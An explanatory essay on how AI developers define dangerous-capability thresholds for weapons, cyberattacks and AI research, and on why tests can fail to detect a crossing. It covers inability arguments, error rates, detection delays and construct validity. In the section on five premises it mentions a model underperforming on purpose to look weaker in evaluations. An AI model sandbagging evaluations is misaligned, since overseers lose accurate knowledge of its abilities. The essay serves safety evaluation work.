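# Measuring dangerous-capability thresholds in AI: why tests can miss a line that has been clearly drawn

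## What capability thresholds say and how they are tested

A capability threshold, also called a red line, is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI model's developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Companies wrote most of the current thresholds. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish policies for the most serious risks of their models. Twelve of them have done so, under titles such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". The policies focus on a few abilities, mainly helping with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Some developers add the ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

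These policies are built on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches ability X, its developer will do Y. Y might be tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy), filters that block dangerous requests, or a halt. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined a series of capability levels, attached protections to each, and promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when X will arrive can accept the same commitment. It promises action to those who expect X soon, and people who think X is decades away give up nothing by agreeing to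 it.

The weak point of a capability threshold is deciding whether a model has reached it, because nobody observes this directly. The required response follows when somebody concludes from tests and judgment that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that, after extra evaluations, the company concluded that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might meet it.

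### Three thresholds in their exact sense

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, it lists the protections Anthropic plans to put in place and, separately, the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

The known-weapons threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The test subject is therefore a fairly ordinary graduate, and the task includes deploying the weapon. Anthropic does not specify how much help counts as significant.

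OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold at its "High" level, which is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the novice would have had anyway, which researchers call uplift. OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. A tester today will naturally compare people using the new model with people using today's internet, which is full of other AI models, so the measured uplift may be much smaller than it would be against the 2021 tools.

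For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace scarce human experts. It imagines a team with millions of dollars, whose members have recent PhDs from top programmes. The model crosses the line if, with its help, the team could design and deploy a new agent from start to finish without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The agent must be able to do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the team must be one that would have needed such a specialist if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

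A model crosses OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of agents recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control, or if it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected laboratory equipment with no human intervention. A model that replaced the missing specialist on a well-funded team, but taught a real specialist little, would cross Anthropic's threshold and might well fall short of OpenAI's.

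Anthropic considers its threshold for the pace of AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so that still faster progress seems likely to follow. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw, also without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

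Doubling has a precise meaning here: two years' progress in one. Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate squares the yearly factor. Anthropic's own example starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold:

$$3 \times 3 = 9, \qquad 9^2 = 81$$

At double the rate, the effective increase over the year would be 81 times (9 × 9), so a threshold of 18 times would be far too low. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic also would not count the threshold as met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace of progress stayed the same, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

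OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's. A company could meet it by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months, or by developing an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Allowing for the different baselines, a company progressing three times as fast as before would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed test. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, based on the models it expects rather than those it has observed.

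### Other companies, laws and the call for red lines

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy has a cyber threshold that a model meets when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold by what a model can do with tools. The model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only the goal. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's current table has no row for cyberattacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so its wording may change.

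Lawmakers have mostly left developers to set their own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that their current models have not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sets a far higher bar for "severe harm", at thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. Both definitions measure harm and do not specify what a model must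 be able to do before that harm becomes likely.

More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories urged governments, rather than companies, to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. They gave examples but left the actual red lines to be negotiated. Some of the examples would prohibit a use of AI, such as putting it in command of nuclear weapons. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule without measuring the model's capabilities, so it is easier to enforce than a capability threshold.

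### What a test consists of

Much of the evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models with each other or with people. Meta's cyber policy, for example, lists reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional level among the abilities that would enable an attack on a well-protected company. In such a challenge, the organisers plant a weakness in a computer system and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The player has to break in and read the string.

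Testers use a sample of tasks, usually harmless or partial stand-ins for the dangerous activity (proxy tasks). In a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, for example, the target system has a known weakness and often no defender watching it. Proxy tasks for biological weapons resemble the real activity even less, because no responsible tester will ask a volunteer to make a weapon.

A language model on its own produces only text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output so it can take the next step, keeps track of what it has tried and decides when to give up. A test score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, and the same model can score much lower with a poor scaffold.

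The number of attempts can change a result beyond recognition. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p*, the chance of success on each try, is 10%, ten independent tries give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But an average score of 10% over many tasks may also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case extra tries add nothing. Whether the success rate for one try or for many matters more also depends on whether the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked and can try again, but a novice with ten different recipes for a toxin may be unable to tell the good one from the nine bad ones. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations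 before October 2024 had not used basic methods such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

Testers then need a way to mark the answers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program checks whether the submitted flag matches the correct one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, although the model may have reached the flag by a shortcut the organisers never intended. A written laboratory plan needs an expert, or another AI model with a marking scheme, to mark it, and competent markers can disagree.

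The last part is the human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. Testers sometimes leave it out. Meta's phrase about a professional's level has no meaning until professionals have tried the challenges with a stated time limit and stated tools. Anthropic once used a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so the human comparison was built into the choice of tasks. Even when a benchmark has all these parts, somebody still has to decide which score would count as crossing the threshold and explain why.

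Developers also use other kinds of evidence. In trials with people, experimenters give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what it gives them. Companies also survey their own researchers about how much faster they work with AI. In trend analysis, developers track scores across successive models to project when one will reach the threshold.

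### Vague thresholds and missed ones

A developer and a critic may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold because the threshold is too vague for any result to settle the matter. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is open to this complaint. Two people could agree on every fact about what the model does for attackers and still disagree about whether the uplift is sufficient or the scale severe. Someone would have to rewrite the threshold, because better testing cannot resolve that disagreement.

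A threshold can also be clear while the tests fail to show that a model has passed it, in which case the tests need improving. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, includes among its conditions that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of discovering new "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not know about, by a factor of at least ten. To measure this, a tester would have to find out what skilled attackers spend now and then pay for long searches with and without the model. The benchmarks measure something else, so a model could cut the cost twelvefold without any change in its scores.

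Many real thresholds have both problems to some degree. Anthropic's research threshold specifies an exact doubling but also uses the imprecise terms "plausible" and "substantially attributable", and the company writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed any of its thresholds. By October 2024 it had stopped fixing tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. Its reason, a fair one, was that tests chosen early may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too soon. But this means that an outsider cannot know beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold.

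Reviewers who have compared the policies find few that a tester could apply as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores, though the reviewers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. The policies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, and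 a company may act better or worse than its policy.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also found that companies' cyberattack thresholds were poorly tied to specific accounts of how an attack would unfold, and that government thresholds were vague or high-level. Of the eight developers whose cyber thresholds they set out, only Magic and Meta used figures. Meta's threshold refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold.

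Many of the thresholds are too vague for the tests to be the only problem. But a vague threshold can still have clear cases on either side. Although nobody has fixed how much help is "significant", a model that reliably led science graduates through making and releasing a known pathogen would be past Anthropic's threshold on any reading. A test that failed to show this would have missed a real crossing. The vagueness causes problems in borderline cases, where a developer can interpret a result as below the threshold and no one can prove otherwise.

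## The argument from a low score to "below the threshold"

A developer who places a model below a threshold usually relies on the argument that the model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every safeguard. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Testers work out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They design proxy tasks that any model able to cause the catastrophe could also do, and they train the model to do those tasks as well as it can. If it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

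Each step rests on an assumption. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole argument for cyberattacks as a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the nuclear and railway industries use to justify a system's risk. It attaches "defeaters" to its claims, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should openly state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. The assumptions come down to five premises.

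### Five premises and what would defeat them

1. The tasks stand for the dangerous capability. This is false if a model can do the dangerous thing while being bad at the tasks, or if the testers overlooked a route to harm. A model that cannot find flaws in software might still talk an employee out of a password.
2. The score is near the best the model can do. Clumsy prompts, missing tools or too few attempts make a model look weaker than it will be in the hands of a determined user. So does a model that underperforms on purpose.
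3. The test can register differences near the threshold. If harmless and dangerous models would get much the same score, or the margin of error is wider than the gap between them, the score cannot place a model on either side.
4. Results carry over to real people and settings. Attackers who work with a model for months and correct its mistakes may get much further than the model did alone in an afternoon's test. They may also get less far, in which case a high score is the misleading one.
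5. The verdict holds until the next test. After release, users build better scaffolds and developers add tools or further training, so a model that was below the threshold in March may be above it in September with the same weights.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and carry it through the argument. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be 59% (0.9⁵). If any premise is false, the low score no longer shows that the model is harmless, although it may still be.

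### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose that anyone who can coach a novice through making a pathogen can also spot what went wrong in a failed experiment. Then a model that cannot troubleshoot experiments cannot coach the novice, and a troubleshooting test can rule out that danger. *Declare and Justify* requires any such test to use a proxy task that is necessary for the dangerous one, meaning that every model with the dangerous ability can also do the proxy task.

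A high score shows that a model is dangerous only if no model without the dangerous ability can do the task. Troubleshooting does not meet this condition. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, points out that a model may diagnose an expert's problem and still be little use to a beginner, who might not know what to ask and has never held a pipette. Righetti calls this the "one-directionality" of the tests, because a model that fails is probably safe but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

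Righetti also proposes a test that could confirm the danger. Researchers would give non-experts $50,000 each, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage lab and perhaps three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. If many of those with the AI mentor succeeded and few of the others did, it would be hard to deny that the model helps novices make viruses. If everyone failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because three months may have been too short or the volunteers less driven than a terrorist.

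One test can seldom both rule a danger out and rule it in, because ruling it out takes an easier test. To rule it out, the test has to be easy enough that every dangerous model passes, which means that many harmless ones pass too. A test hard enough to fail every harmless model will also fail some dangerous ones. A developer can set two marks on the same test, a low one below which the danger is ruled out and a high one above which it is ruled in, but a score in between doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion under the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter from Anthropic explained that staff often called the lower mark the "yellow line", the score past which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line.

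In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the same results were not enough to argue that the risk was high, and the company called this a "zone of ambiguity". Righetti had warned in August 2024 that models might match experts on every available test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify burdensome measures. Developers had been replacing each test with a slightly harder one as models passed it, and he thought they should instead start from a test that would convince people and work backwards.

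### Why failure proves less than success

One success shows that a model can do a task. To show that it cannot, a tester would have to rule out success with any prompt, scaffold, number of attempts or further training, and nobody can try them all. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success sets a lower bound on a model's ability but failure does not set an upper bound.

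One example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It first exploited 5% of the cases on a benchmark of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. In a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A tester who took 5% as the model's maximum would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

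A success can also be a flawed lower bound on a model's capability, because the model may have found the answer online or seen it in training. Even if the model solved the task itself, the result is a lower bound only on its ability at the proxy task. That is little evidence about the dangerous activity unless the proxy is good enough that success on it implies the model can do the dangerous activity too.

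Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Whether they are right depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model, and the arithmetic is worth doing. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. The test flags 70% of the models that have crossed and, by mistake, 10% of those that have not. This time it raises no flag. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 have crossed and the test misses 90 of them. Of the 700 that have not crossed, it correctly leaves 630 alone. The chance that an unflagged model has crossed is therefore

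$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.72} = 12.5\%$$

The tester's suspicion has dropped by more than half, but a one-in-eight chance of releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons is still worrying. If the test flagged 95% of crossing models instead of 70%, it would miss only 15 of the 300, and the remaining chance would be 15 in 645, or about 2%. A low score can therefore be strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, if the test rarely misses models that cross it.

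The same calculation shows why a test that is good for ruling out a dangerous capability may be useless for ruling it in. Suppose the test still flags 95% of dangerous models, but its tasks are so easy that it also flags 60% of harmless ones. The absence of a flag still lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 5%, but a flag raises it to only about 40%.

Adding tests helps to the extent that they miss different dangerous models. If two tests each catch 70% of dangerous models, err independently, and both fail to flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4.5%. If both tests miss dangerous models for the same reason, such as a poor scaffold used in both, the chance stays near 12.5%, about what it was after one test.

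To measure the 70% or 95%, a tester would need a set of models already known to have crossed the threshold, and no such set exists for biological weapons. In practice, the figure is somebody's judgment about the first four premises. A tester who believes it is 95% when it is really 70% will put the remaining risk at 2% when it is 12.5%.

### How late a series of tests can be

Developers test one model after another, so it also matters how far past the threshold models will have got before a test picks it up. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and suppose that AI systems climb it steadily. At each level *u* the tests have some sensitivity *r(u)*, the rate at which they detect an ability of that severity when it is there. The testers' estimate is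 the highest level at which any test has detected something, which makes it a lower bound. If systems have really reached level *y* and the threshold is at *y\**, the chance that the tests have not yet shown the crossing is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the systems' true level. Tests aimed below the threshold don't count toward it, however many there are.

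In the simplest case, the threshold is at level 5 and the sensitivity is the same everywhere. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that systems reach level 10 before the tests detect the crossing is $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$, or about 8%. When the tests detect it, they are on average 1.5 steps late, where a step is the time systems take to climb one level. Tests four times as sensitive reduce the average delay to half a step.

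Tests are much more likely to miss a crossing if testing thins out just past the threshold, which can easily happen because harder tests take more money and time to build. Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker set of tests then had a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether, and the stronger set about 10%. When they moved the threshold up into the thinly tested range, the chance of a miss rose above 80% for both.

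If testers put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they see little of a model's progress towards it and may have no safeguards ready when a test raises the alarm. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between tests near the current level and harder ones.

The numbers are illustrative. The model leaves out false alarms and puts every danger on one scale, and Bova and colleagues found it hard to estimate a real sensitivity from any of the published evaluations they examined. I would trust the general pattern more than the figures.

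### OpenAI's biology results for o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and placed it below its "High" threshold for biology, which covers helping novices. OpenAI's safety report, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), contains four biology tests. OpenAI ran them partly on "helpful-only" versions trained not to refuse dangerous questions.

| Test | How people did | How o3 did |
|---|---|---|
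| Written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | No human comparison | Above 20% at every stage (helpful-only version) |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments | 40% on average | 59% |
| 108 open questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median PhD scientist 42%, expert consensus 54% | One version above the median, none above the consensus |
| Questions on hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

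On all three tests with a human comparison, at least one version of o3 beat the typical person tested, and on the last it beat about four in five PhD experts. No version beat the expert consensus on either of the two tests that had one. The verdict depends heavily on which comparison counts. A novice would presumably gain a lot from an adviser as good as the median PhD scientist, so it is not obvious why a model should have to beat an expert consensus to reach a threshold about novices. A defender of the verdict can fairly reply that answering quiz questions is very different from coaching someone in a lab, but that point concerns premise 4 and would apply equally if o3 had scored 100%.

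OpenAI was not very confident that its models were below the threshold. It wrote that several of its biology tests showed them "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It also described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models could do. A lower bound just under the threshold is weak evidence that a model is below it.

The virology score has another problem, which bears on premise 3. OpenAI's older model o1 also scored 59%, so the test showed no progress from o1 to o3. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used their harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

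Readers of the report could not tell what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, which is a common problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard that asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three gave concrete conditions that would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, and none fully described how the testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best. Anthropic published a threshold for individual benchmarks but did not explain how it would combine the results into an overall conclusion.

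Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the test in a harder format. Still, readers learn very little about whether either model is dangerous if they see only that the new one beats the old one.

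The audit covers three reports from one spring and grades what developers wrote down, which may be less than they knew. Reed and colleagues also accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of binding itself to a cutoff. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the developer could revise later. A developer would seem to lose little by publishing that.

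The scores are consistent with o3 being on either side of the threshold, so the verdict must have rested on judgments from outside the tests, such as how much manual skill a novice needs. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published that June, acknowledged that the company's assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon. The same month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology. The *ChatGPT agent* system card described this as a precaution and said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Between April and July, OpenAI had changed how it acted when its tests were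 inconclusive.

### What low scores can still establish

Most models are far below a threshold, and the inability argument works well for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice among leading developers, describes a sequence of tests that starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. Testers first compare the new model with an older one the developer already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks, they can usually stop there. If it does better, they test it on bottlenecks, the skills that experts think novices lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Only if the model does well on those do they need to simulate the threat itself, by having novices attempt a long portion of a harmless equivalent task with and without the model's help.

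The first step works even if testers don't know exactly where the threshold lies. But any mistake in the verdict on the older model carries over to the new one, and the step can miss a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. These are minor worries for a small model that scores below the leading models on every benchmark.

Testers can also have an advantage over the people they are worried about. A developer can fine-tune its model on dangerous tasks and switch off its refusals, which an amateur using the public version cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart, despite their scepticism, accept that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs with little money or expertise. So a low score is better evidence that a model is below a threshold about novices than below one about governments. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the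 developer publishes them.

A second approach relies on warning signs. A model will probably be able to help with simple attacks before sophisticated ones, so Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest dangerous scenarios first. A model that fails those is unlikely to manage the harder ones. Developers can also watch for precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and use the time in between to prepare safeguards.

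Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests, so that both appear before the next test, a problem that more frequent testing would fix. Or the dangerous ability may arrive with its supposed precursor, or without it, because some third improvement produced both or opened another route. Testing more often would not help then, since there would be no warning to catch. How likely this is remains an open question and may well differ between fields. In cyberattacks, the easier skills are steps in the harder ones, which gives some reason to expect them first. In biology, a model trained on genetic data might identify a danger that no human had thought to test for.

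Even when the warnings come, they only postpone the problem. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect developers to rely on inability arguments until their models become too capable for them. Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to show that people will not be able to use the ability to cause unacceptable harm, and a capability test cannot show that.

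## Construct validity: does the test measure the dangerous ability?

The inability argument starts from the premise that the tasks in a test represent the dangerous capability. Psychologists have decades of experience with the problem of whether a test represents what it is meant to measure, because they too test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct that the testers say it measures.

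Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained that construct validation becomes necessary when no outside measure is good enough to settle what a score means. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks wants to know who will work well, and he has an outside measure because he can later compare the scores with the work. Dangerous capabilities are an extreme case of the problem, because the outside measure would require a volunteer to make a weapon.

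Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this point to AI. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but concluding that it has reached human-expert reasoning requires much more evidence. Similarly, a low score on hacking puzzles may be good evidence that a model cannot solve such puzzles but poor evidence that it could not help a criminal gang.

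### How to check what a test measures

Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. To achieve it, the tester defines the full range of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically. For cyberattacks, the range would include finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving through a network, evading defenders and deceiving employees. A benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles mostly tests finding and exploiting flaws, so it has poor content validity as a test of whole attacks, however many puzzles it contains.

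Criterion validity is how well a test's scores agree with an independent measure of what the tester cares about. For example, biologists could mark a model's laboratory protocols on paper, then follow the protocols and check whether the marks match the results. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes laboratory checks of AI-written protocols at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation.

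Psychologists say a test has predictive validity when its scores predict an outside measure taken later. A biology test has it if models with higher scores go on to help novices more in the laboratory. There is some reason to doubt that they do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the chatbots in a 2025 trial often gave novices wrong advice, at a time when the best models already outscored most virologists on a written test.

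The remaining two checks compare tests with each other. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wrote that a test should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A multiple-choice test of hacking and a live hacking exercise should rank AI models in much the same order. If a virology test ranks models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, the virology test may be measuring general knowledge.

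A test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s is a classic failure of construct validity. Its parts on remembering faces, getting jokes and recognising states of mind correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of an ordinary mental-alertness test that used a similar kind of task. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

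Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test measures a mixture of the ability and the method. Someone who is good at multiple choice tends to score higher on multiple-choice tests in any subject. To separate the two, a tester has to measure at least two abilities, each with at least two methods.

### Two ways to fail

Messick grouped the threats to construct validity into two kinds. A test can leave out important parts of the ability, or its score can reflect something else. He thought every test has both problems to some extent.

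Either fault can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A biology test that leaves out manual skill may overstate the danger, because the model passes without doing the hard part. If a cyber test leaves out persuasion, a model that would have got into a company's systems by persuading employees to give it access looks harmless. A developer trying to rule out a danger should therefore worry most about routes to harm that are easier for the model than the ones in the test.

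When a score reflects something other than the ability being tested, the test may be too hard or too easy for irrelevant reasons. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that poor readers fail because of the reading. A strict answer format can cause the same problem for an AI model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared some of their results with an older set of scores for the same models. On four benchmarks that required an exact match to a short written answer, the two sets of rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.25. On the ten other benchmarks that the two studies shared, the correlation was 0.74. The likely cause of the disagreement was that the models were shown worked examples first in the older study but not in the new one. A model that knows the answer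 but words it wrongly gets zero, which in a dangerous-capability test makes the model look safer than it is.

Irrelevant easiness comes from clues in the questions or from material the test-taker already knows. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* reports a test that used multiple-choice questions about the Glianorex, an imaginary organ that no model could have learned about in training. Models averaged 64% and physicians 27%. The models often chose correct answers by using shallow cues and test-taking strategies. Language models had written the questions and may have left patterns in them that other language models can easily pick up.

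Not every such success is cheating, though. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur (2026) gave reasoning models the answer choices without the question. The models often did well, partly by inferring the missing question. That takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high score without the question is a reason to examine the test more closely but doesn't prove that the test is worthless.

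### What the audits found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

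In 27% of the benchmarks, the makers used at least some material because it was readily available, and in another 12% they used only such material. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. A cyber benchmark built from old hacking competitions could have the same defect, since organisers choose puzzles that a team can finish in a weekend.

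When two experts read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also covers academic conferences, while companies and government institutes build many of the dangerous-capability tests and may never submit them to a conference. Its figures therefore describe the habits of the field those testers come from.

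Most safety benchmarks look only for kinds of risk that are already known. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) coded 210 benchmarks using ideas from risk management and safety engineering. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a standard list of harmful requests. Another 33 searched for new versions of known risks, and only two looked for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 specified which risks they covered.

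In 143 of the benchmarks, the model got one message and gave one reply. A person trying to make a weapon would spend weeks sending follow-up questions, photographs and failed results, so these tests leave out most of the help a model could give. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, so a model that completes nine steps out of ten scores the same as one that stops at the first.

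Yu and colleagues call a benchmark score a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because the benchmark's makers turn an abstract danger into a set of prompts and then turn the replies into a number. Halving that number need not halve the danger. Many of these benchmarks measure a model's behaviour, such as how often it refuses, rather than its ability, though Yu and colleagues regard their counts as indicative. But the gap between one exchange and a long project is just as wide for a capability test.

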